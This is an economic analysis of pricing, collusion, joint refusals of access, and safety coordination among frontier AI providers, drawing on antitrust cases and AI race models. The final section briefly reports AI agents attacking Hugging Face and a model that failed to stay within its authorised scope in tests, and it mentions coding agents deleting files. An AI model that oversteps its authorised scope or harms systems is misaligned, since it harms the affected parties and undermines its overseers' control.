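Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). That left about 45 percent of revenue for everything else. The computing spending probably includes training, so the margin on answering requests was probably higher. A year earlier, computing and infrastructure spending was about twice the company's revenue.

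Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss is a poor guide to its prices, since about $72.4 billion of it came from accounting adjustments to debt and other instruments that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a profit of $1.6 billion on an adjusted measure. On either figure, the company was close to breaking even while its sales grew 14-fold. This is some evidence against large collusive profits, though a company can also roughly break even by spending all it earns on its next model.

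Subscriptions look cheaper than API access for people who use them heavily. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Anthropic said in July 2025 that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models. In November 2026, according to Libnanews, Anthropic was offering some subscribers monthly API credits equal to the full price of their plan, $100 or $200. Light users presumably offset some of the cost of serving heavy users.

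### Competition, land grab or predation?

The simplest explanation for low prices is that providers have to match their rivals' prices or lose customers. Küsters and Kullas broadly take this view of the market for models in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (2026). In 2024 they worried that one firm might take the whole market, but two years later they found it "notably more competitive than we anticipated".

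A provider could also be charging low prices to win customers it expects to keep, then raising its price later. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $25 to serve. After a year the provider has lost $60. If it then charges $30 and the subscriber stays, it recovers the loss in another year. Google's introductory prices fit this pattern, but some of its rivals' discounts lasted. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary price in June 2026 and made that price permanent in August. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for three months and, before that period ended, released a successor at half the discounted price.

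When AI providers stop keeping prices low to win market share, the result could look very much like a cartel. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on investors who will eventually want profits, so they might raise prices in the same quarter without any agreement to do so.

Predation means trying to drive out rivals by charging less than cost. American courts require proof that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the predator was likely to recover its losses afterwards. In the worked market, a firm that charged $1 and supplied all 90 units buyers wanted would lose $90 per period. If driving out its rivals took four periods, it would need more than two periods of full monopoly profit to recover its losses. In practice it would have trouble keeping a monopoly that long, because dozens of companies can host open-weight models. The reported margins also suggest that API prices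 are above running costs, so a claim of predation would more plausibly concern subscriptions.

### Tests for collusion

Economists use tests called screens to look for unusual patterns in price data and identify markets worth investigating. Screens can't prove an agreement between companies. Küsters and Kullas recommend that the European Commission assess AI markets every month, partly with automated tools, because an ordinary investigation takes three to five years and the market can reverse several times during that period.

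One screen for collusion looks for rivals that change prices together when no shared cost has changed. Applying it to AI models would require chip rental rates, electricity prices and each provider's cost of running each model. Outsiders don't know the running costs, and even the public costs can mislead. In November 2026 the rental price of AI chips rose while average model prices fell, according to EconoTimes. Anyone using rental rates to measure cost would have expected model prices to rise.

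Another screen looks for prices that barely change. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Abrantes-Metz and colleagues studied seafood suppliers that had rigged bids for frozen perch. After the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16 percent and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. The screen would flag list prices for closed models because they rarely change, but it would also flag many software subscriptions. To be informative, it would need the prices that large customers actually pay.

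Investigators also look for a structural break, a date at which prices start to follow a different pattern. The best candidate is the first half of 2026, when Zhu's index stopped falling. Collusion could explain this, but so could a chip shortage like the one that caused Anthropic's outages that spring. The index had also fallen mostly when cheap new models arrived, so it would stay flat during a few months without an important one. Large price cuts began at the end of July. To use this test properly, an investigator would have to name in advance an event that might have started a cartel, such as a meeting, instead of searching the data for a suspicious date.

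The most ambitious test estimates how strongly customers respond to price, then calculates the margin each firm would choose on its own. Nevo (2001) did this for breakfast cereal, an industry economists had long suspected of near-collusion, and found that independent pricing of differentiated brands could explain its high margins.

For a firm with one product, the most profitable gross margin is 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. Demirer and colleagues' preferred elasticity of about 1.1 implies a margin of 91 percent without collusion, well above OpenAI's reported 70 percent. If the true elasticity were 3, an independent firm would choose a margin of only 33 percent, and a 70 percent margin would need another explanation. The true elasticity could well be higher than 1.1, because their estimate misses customers who switch slowly. Comparing margins can't clearly show whether prices are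 competitive until someone measures the elasticity better.

A court would want evidence of an agreement as well as odd prices, but the agreement need not be between sellers. In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, claiming that its exclusive deal to supply OpenAI's computing power had restricted supply and inflated the price of ChatGPT. The complaint concerned a contract between a supplier and its customer, not an agreement between rival providers on prices.

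### The launches of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models at lower prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output, half the price of its predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, a fifth less than Opus 5. Woolf describes the companies' price cuts that summer as a "clear tit-for-tat".

Collusion is an unlikely explanation for these two launches. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 at exactly the price OpenAI had been charging for GPT-5.6 Sol since 21 August, and OpenAI halved that price on the day of Anthropic's launch. Companies that had shared their price plans would probably not have done this. Anthropic also gave a cost reason for its price, saying that Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than Opus 5. A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and halved its price for re-reading stored text to 5 percent of its input price,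 the same share that Anthropic charged for Opus 5.5.

OpenAI may have undercut Anthropic by less than the gap in list prices, because GPT-6 Sol performed badly in Woolf's judgement. List prices also leave out discounts. And two companies can compete hard over mid-priced models while avoiding a price war over their best ones.

Prices for the best models moved more closely together, with OpenAI matching Anthropic's list prices in both September and November. A tacitly colluding follower would do this, but an independent one might too. If demand responds to price as weakly as Demirer and colleagues estimate, OpenAI would have lost money by undercutting Anthropic. But in November the two still charged different prices for re-reading stored text, at 20 cents per million tokens on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 40 cents on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Woolf estimates that such re-reading accounts for at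 least 96 percent of spending on tokens for coding agents, so this difference could matter more than the headline price.

To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need OpenAI's running costs and its internal discussion of why it matched Anthropic's $8 in November instead of charging, say, $7.

### What coordinated pricing would look like, and who would pay

Because costs keep falling, providers could avoid price competition without raising list prices, by passing on less of the savings. Application developers, who buy tokens to run their products, would be the first to pay. Suppose an app uses $15 of tokens per user each month, and competition would have cut that to $10. If the providers pass on only half of the saving, the developer pays $12.50. Competing developers would face the same cost, so the developer would probably charge its users more than it would have under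 competition. Under US federal law, usually only direct buyers can sue a cartel for damages, so the app's users would mostly have to rely on state law.

Subscribers would be more likely to notice tighter usage limits than a higher price. One company that tightens its limits may just be short of chips. It would be more worrying if several did so within weeks while their costs were falling, but that had not happened by late 2026. TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026), one person's record of changes to subscriptions for AI coding tools, logged eight changes at OpenAI between early August and 20 September. Five favoured users and none made the plans worse. When OpenAI tightened its limits in November, Anthropic relaxed its own.

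Providers could also withdraw cheap older models, which would mainly hurt developers who run simple tasks in large volumes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scheduled retirements between 30 November and 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin. OpenAI's list included GPT-5 nano, which cost 5 cents for input and 40 cents for output and had contributed most to the largest monthly fall in Zhu's index. A developer who moved to GPT-6 Luna, at 10 and 50 cents, would pay about 45 percent more for the usual mix of tokens, though for a better model. Anthropic was retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost $3 and $15, but its replacement cost less, at $2 and $10. Old models also occupy chips that newer ones could use, so providers have good reason to retire them even without coordinating. They can't withdraw open-weight models that others already host.

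Large companies would lose most if providers reduced discounts. A company that buys $10 million worth of tokens at list prices with a 20 percent discount pays $8 million. If the discount shrinks to 10 percent, its bill rises by an eighth, to $9 million. An index of list prices such as Zhu's would not show the change.

Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were receiving about $123 billion a year from enterprise customers in September 2026. If coordination raised their prices by 10 percent, customers who bought the same amount would pay $12.3 billion more per year. Some would instead buy less and lose the benefit of the use they gave up.

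Slower releases could cost customers as much as higher prices would. Zhu found that customers gained almost entirely from better models, not from price cuts on existing ones. If the price of a given ability normally fell by 40 percent a year, a six-month halt in new releases would leave customers paying about 29 percent more for that ability than they otherwise would, even if every list price stayed the same.

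## Could providers decide together who gets access?

Providers can harm a customer more by all refusing to serve it than by raising its price. A company that builds its product on Claude can pay more if Anthropic raises its price, or move to GPT if Anthropic cuts it off. If every provider of a comparable model turned the company away, it might have to close.

### One refusal or several

An American company may generally choose its customers, and it may refuse to sell to a competitor. The exceptions fall under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint lift ticket with the fourth and would not sell it tickets even at the ordinary price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner, but in *Trinko* (2004) placed that case near the outer limit of liability. *Antitrust for the AI Era*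 (Kanter, 2026) points out that the exception survives, citing the 2020 *Viamedia* ruling, in which an appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had abolished it. But the plaintiff must first prove monopoly power, which is hard while customers can choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Section 1 applies when competitors agree to refuse a customer, even if none of them is a monopolist. Lawyers call such an agreement a group boycott. The FTC sees no antitrust problem when a firm decides on its own not to sell at the going price, but it does see one when competitors agree to refuse, especially if together they have market power.

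In *Klor's* (1959), a department store persuaded appliance makers and distributors not to supply the small shop next door. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this could be unlawful per se, even though many other nearby shops sold the same appliances. The Court narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that the expulsion was unlawful per se only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. Otherwise, the rule of reason applies.

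OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably meet the market-power condition, since Menlo estimates that they receive 95 percent of enterprise spending on model APIs. A court might still decline to treat their agreement as per se illegal if the motive was safety. Bona Law, a law firm, cites *Craftsmen Limousine v. Ford* (2004), in which Ford and a trade association kept a limousine maker from advertising in the association's publications. The appeals court applied the rule of reason because safety concerns lay behind the agreement, which gave the defendants a chance to justify it but did not establish that it was legal.

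### Competing with their own customers

Providers increasingly sell applications as well as models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that they need revenue from applications to pay for data centres, because models are becoming a commodity. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, competes with Cursor, a coding tool that was one of Anthropic's best customers.

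Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models "to build a competing product or service", which could cover almost any application Anthropic decides to copy. The Google and OpenAI clauses that Brookings quotes are narrower, covering only competing models. Anthropic has also restricted access the most. In 2025 it limited access for the coding tool Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it, and then cut off OpenAI itself for testing Claude against the forthcoming GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

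A provider that refuses access on its own often loses more than it gains. Suppose an independent coding app splits its 300 users equally among three providers, and each provider earns $6 per user, or $600. Each provider also has its own coding app, which earns $15 per user. If one provider cuts the independent app off, the app moves that work to the other two, and perhaps 10 users switch to the provider's own app. The provider gives up $600 to gain $150.

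If all three refuse, the app has to use a weaker model and might lose 180 users, 60 to each provider. Each provider would then earn $900 instead of $600, but one that broke the boycott could serve all 300 users alone and earn $1,800 until the others noticed. If the others then resumed supply as well, the boycott would hold only with a δ of at least 0.75. A boycott therefore needs monitoring and punishment, just as a price cartel does.

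Brookings similarly argues, without calculations, that app developers can switch to another provider unless all the leading providers enforce exclusionary policies at once. It sees little remedy in current American law if the providers did so independently. It favours a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but doubts that Congress will pass one.

### OpenAI and Cursor

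SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models before then. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

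OpenAI also had a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. But it was a weak way to deprive a competitor of models. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of the company's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, and developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts.

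Anthropic did not join in. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, it promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Competitors behave this way when a rival turns away business, but Anthropic also had reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, from which it rents computing power.

OpenAI then changed its mind, extending Cursor's access on 12 November and announcing a new agreement on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes the GPT-6 family and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models' outputs. Neither company disclosed the price. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses about the motive, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares. This refusal by one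 provider lasted less than a hundred days and never took full effect.

### Restrictions that several providers share

Each of the leading providers bans customers from using its outputs to train a competing model. Each would want this ban even if its rivals had none, because the ban loses it few sales and a model trained to copy Claude, for example, would take customers mainly from Anthropic. Similar clauses are therefore weak evidence of an agreement. xAI also has such a clause, according to OpenAI, although Musk called training on rivals' outputs an industry standard. An agreement would be a better explanation if Google and OpenAI suddenly adopted Anthropic's wider ban on competing products and both enforced it against the same app company.

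Excluding a country needs more explanation because the provider gives up paying customers. OpenAI blocked API use from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are majority-owned from China or another unsupported country. Both could cite national security and the risk of copying, and Chinese law requires public chatbots to register with the authorities. The difference in timing and scope also suggests separate decisions. Sometimes the government makes the decision, and providers that obey the same order don't need to agree with one another. In 2026 the United States ordered a suspension of all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under its export controls.

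Providers also reserve their strongest cyber features for approved users. Anthropic had three tiers of access by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, with the fewest restrictions for organisations that test systems such as power grids. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber a limited release. A provider has its own reason to be careful, since it could face lawsuits and lose customers if its model helped someone shut down a hospital.

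A provider that restricts access to prevent attacks has less reason to do so once a rival sells the same capability freely. Attackers can use the rival's model instead, so the careful provider loses sales without preventing many attacks. Each provider's willingness to restrict access therefore depends partly on what it expects the others to do, which gives even well-meaning providers a motive to agree on restrictions. Providers could set separate rules on who qualifies independently, but a common list of approved customers would be much harder to explain without an agreement.

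### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its Mythos Preview model generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic instead gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing.

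According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Members were to use the model for defensive security work, and the partners were to share information and best practices with one another as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Fable 5. Anthropic promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned.

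In *ProMarket*, a University of Chicago publication on competition, Madhavi Singh argued that the project risked breaching section 1. She claimed that the members were exchanging technical information in private, which could align their conduct, and that they might be taking part in a joint refusal to deal by keeping the model to themselves. Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike had the model while smaller security firms did not. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also absent, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had chosen the members.

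The claim of a joint refusal is the weaker one. Anthropic says it decided who got its model. A customer that accepts access does not, by doing so, agree to keep others out. The case would resemble *Klor's* if Google had asked Anthropic to exclude a competing browser, but nothing public suggests that it did. The exchange of information clearly involves several firms, some of which compete, but a report of a flaw in Linux does not help them fix prices.

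Singh also doubted that Mythos was dangerous. She recalled that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not appear after release. The evidence of danger is stronger for Mythos. CNA reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of its partners, but it would have to be very wrong for the capability to be harmless. Releasing the model to everyone would have let attackers look for the same flaws before anyone had repaired them.

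Protecting the public is a good reason to deny access to attackers, but not to honest competitors of the companies that already have it. Suppose two browsers each have 100 flaws that a model could find. One browser's maker has access to the model for six months and repairs 80 of them, while its rival has no access. When attackers get a similar model, they can exploit 20 flaws in the first browser and 100 in the second. The rival loses customers and its users are less safe, so protecting the public is a reason to give the rival access too.

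Anthropic did widen access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* in June 2026. It required them to meet its security standards and chose those whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. In October it merged the project into its tiered programme, which takes applications from security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. This expansion makes it unlikely that Anthropic was trying to protect Google and CrowdStrike from competition. Still, the first members had a head start of at least two months, and the US government now helps Anthropic vet applicants.

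As a remedy, Singh proposed a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could limit how long exclusive access lasts and keep members from using the model to improve their ordinary products.

### Joint action against copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum. People familiar with the matter said the purpose was to detect "adversarial distillation", meaning distillation that breaks a provider's terms. According to Claw Times, a small site that relayed the story, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. No public account establishes whether the companies share only technical signs of copying or also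 the names of suspected customers.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Pooling data helps providers catch this kind of copying. Suppose a copier splits 12 million requests equally among three providers, and each provider would notice a pattern only after 6 million. Each would see only 4 million requests and miss the pattern, but they would notice it if they pooled their data.

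Providers that share detection methods but decide separately whom to block are enforcing their own contracts. An agreement that all three will block any company one of them names is much closer to a boycott, and the targets are competitors. The FTC's *Illegal Business Practices* lists boycotts as illegal when they are meant to keep a firm out of a market or put a competitor at a disadvantage. The providers would answer that they are stopping fraud, which is a strong defense if the blocked company has thousands of fake accounts but a weak one if it is a start-up that pays its bills and asks the models a lot of questions.

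A shared list also makes mistakes more harmful. If three providers each wrongly flag 2 percent of honest heavy users, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three flag a given honest heavy user is 8 in a million. If all three act on one provider's list, that chance rises to 2 percent.

Protection against copying benefits customers, because companies will not pay to develop new models that others can copy at once. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until a close copy appears, and nothing afterwards. Its developer needs eight months to break even. If the copy arrives after four, the developer loses $2 billion and would not have trained the model had it expected this. If joint enforcement delays the copy until two years after release, the developer makes $8 billion. Providers would prefer this longer delay, but customers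 would wait 16 months longer for cheap copies than the developer needed to recover its investment.

US authorities estimate that American companies lose billions of dollars in revenue a year to adversarial distillation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Some of that money is saved by customers who pay less, and so far the leaders still earn a large premium over open-weight models despite the copying. Both points favour narrow cooperation against fraud over a joint effort to shut off distillation, which is one of the few cheap ways to catch up.

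### What open-weight models can replace

Open-weight models limit the damage a joint refusal could do to most app developers. Brookings judged in March 2026 that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5 could write code about as well as American models at a far lower price. An app company that lost access to Claude, GPT and Gemini could rent such a model from one of many hosts or run it on its own machines. A newcomer could also train its own model on the outputs of an open-weight model whose licence allows it, such as DeepSeek-R1, though that model would be weaker than the closed ones.

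Some customers could not switch easily. A bank or government agency may refuse to use a Chinese model. Companies that sell long, difficult programming work need the best model available, and a delay of a few months could lose them customers to the providers' own applications. The delay could grow if providers acted together against distillation and slowed the open-weight developers that depend on it.

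Open-weight models help least with advanced cyber capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Until one of them releases the weights of such a model, a security firm that every closed provider rejects has no equal substitute. Once one does, attackers can use the model as soon as the firm can, so the firm will have no time to fix its customers' software first.

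## Would coordination make models safer or less safe?

Providers could agree to test every model for longer before release or to spend less on testing. Their preference would depend largely on whether their customers reward speed or safety.

### What customers reward

Suppose two providers share a market worth 100, and each must decide whether to test its next model thoroughly. A provider that gains an edge takes 20 from the other. If customers reward speed, a provider gains the edge by skipping the tests, but it can expect to lose 15 from accidents. If customers reward safety, it gains the edge by testing, which costs 10.

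| | Customers reward speed | Customers reward safety |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 each | 40 each |
| Neither tests | 35 each | 50 each |
| Only one tests | 30 for the tester, 55 for the other | 60 for the tester, 30 for the other |

When customers reward speed, each provider earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and earn 35 each. An agreement to test would raise their profits to 50 each. When customers reward safety, each provider earns more by testing, so both test and earn 40 each. An agreement not to test would raise their profits to 50 each but harm the public.

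Accidents can also hurt people who have no dealings with either provider. If each untested model does 30 of harm to these outsiders, the agreement to test prevents 60 of harm to them, and the agreement not to test causes 60. Suppose instead that customers reward neither speed nor safety, testing still costs 10, and outsiders bear all the harm. Neither provider will test, with or without an agreement, because testing only costs them money. A law that made each provider pay for more than a third of the harm from its untested model would give it a reason to test.

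Both agreements need a threat of punishment to hold. If one violation ends the agreement permanently, the agreement to test holds when δ is at least 0.25, and the agreement not to test holds when δ is at least 0.5. These thresholds depend on the numbers chosen, but whatever the numbers, the harmful agreement not to test is probably easier to police. A provider that breaks it by testing gains nothing until it tells customers, which also alerts its rival, whereas a provider can skip promised tests secretly.

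Real markets contain both kinds of customer, and a small minority of careful ones can be enough to make testing worthwhile. In the market that rewards speed, if more than an eighth of the contested 20 goes to the provider that tests, a provider no longer gains by skipping the tests. But customers can reward safety only if they can see it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that buyers can judge a complex model any better than passengers can judge aviation software. They also point out that a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians, who had no say in buying it.

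### Models of a race

The best-known formal model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), resembles a market that rewards speed. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

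Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival. However, the team would have won one time in n without the cut, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain, seε/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

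The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20. Information raises the risk because a leading team that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Adding teams can instead lower the risk. If μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers it from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

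In this model, the race happens once and the leader takes everything, however slim its lead. But frontier providers release one model after another, and the lead changes often. Askell and colleagues allow for such a perpetual race, but they warn that being first may bring little advantage, which would give companies less reason to cut corners. They list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety: the companies trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none does, lose little if they cooperate alone, and gain little by cheating. In the market that rewards speed, a provider gains only 5 by cheating and loses only 5 by testing alone. Raising the edge from 20 to 30 would triple both.

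### Do the results survive other assumptions?

Later work casts doubt on the claim that information is dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. *Information in risky technology races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities helps early in development, and cautions against relying on any single model of the race.

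What the information is about also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. A firm continues while the percentage gain in its profits from further work exceeds the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Slightly faster news can make things worse when trust is moderate, because a firm may then wait for its rival to stop first. Firms in this model learn whether their rivals have stopped, which they would need to know to keep a promise to stop, whereas teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how close their rivals are.

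In more recent models, as in that of Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually add risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. With enough firms, each keeps racing even though it expects winning to leave it worse off, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt it anyway. More firms also make price collusion harder, as noted earlier, so a merger between two providers could make AI models both safer and more expensive.

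Coordination's effect on safety depends on whether a firm can get ahead of its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that if all developers published their research immediately, they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, even while competing. This is because none could gain a lead and each would bear the full danger its research added. Gan concedes that real open releases are late and incomplete.

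The threat of a larger catastrophe doesn't necessarily deter firms from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors deploy early however large the shared loss would be. But in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can slow down, speed up and respond to each other, and a high enough risk rules out constant racing. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until release.

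In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Restraint by one developer achieves much less. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose a value for how strongly speed affects the prize that would make developers race at the assumed pace. No such value exists if the race is assumed to take less than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed is assumed to be below about 12 percent.

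The benefit of delay also depends on safety research continuing in the meantime. Gan's equations imply that if all the danger came from having models in use, and advanced models were no more dangerous than earlier ones, slowing down would only add months of exposure.

Firms that coordinated perfectly would still serve their own interests, which can differ widely from the public's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms gain more from staying at a safe pace than from racing only if the risk of disaster exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research relative to full-speed development, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If g is 0.5 and profits grow by 4 percent a month, the threshold is 2 percent a month. Two perfectly coordinated firms would therefore accept any risk below that, which could mean about a 20 percent chance of disaster per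 year.

Coordination could bring a risky release forward. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) analyze two firms that each choose between releasing a model now and testing it first. Competition often makes both release too early. But if tests are imprecise and the two models share the same flaws, each firm may wait to learn from the other's release, even though their joint profit would be highest if both released immediately. Choi and colleagues propose using liability to align the firms' joint interest with the public's. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firms would have to pay for a quarter of the total harm under their condition.

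*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market closer to the one that rewards safety. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and the firms lose money when accidents happen. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, so an agreement among them would probably reduce that investment. The provider itself may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model. The analysis covers everyday failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

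### Has rivalry made providers less careful?

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive also said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

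This is good evidence that competition shapes what a provider will promise, but weaker evidence about what providers do, since Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Dropping a burdensome promise also suited its business. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the same reasoning, along with stricter commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This arrangement works like tacit collusion to keep safeguards high, and it requires Anthropic to be able to see what its rivals do.

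Other companies have reserved similar freedom. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. In that year's version of its own framework, Google DeepMind warned that one company's precautions do much less good if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

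The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas a tester of GPT-4 had six months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, so the shorter time doesn't by itself prove that the tests were worse.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's behaviour. These findings came from exploratory analysis. Every version of the game included a rival, so the experiment can't show how players would have behaved without competition.

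### Reasons to be careful anyway

According to Clubic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in September 2026 that providers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product and a careless company will fall behind. This argument is most convincing when the customer is the one harmed, for instance when a coding agent deletes a company's files. The incentive does little to protect third parties, such as a hospital attacked by criminals using a model, because the criminals are satisfied with the product.

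Safety helps sell models to some businesses, but it is hard to say how much. Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer, yet much of its lead in enterprise sales comes from its coding tool, and some customers complained about Fable 5's guardrails.

Providers also slowed down without an agreement in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

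OpenAI's pause in August followed a public failure, which presumably raised the company's estimate of how much it would lose from the next one. In the market that rewards speed, each provider tests even without an agreement once it expects to lose more than 20 from accidents. The pauses were also short. They show that a provider can withstand a delay of some weeks, but halting for a year while rivals kept going would be much harder.

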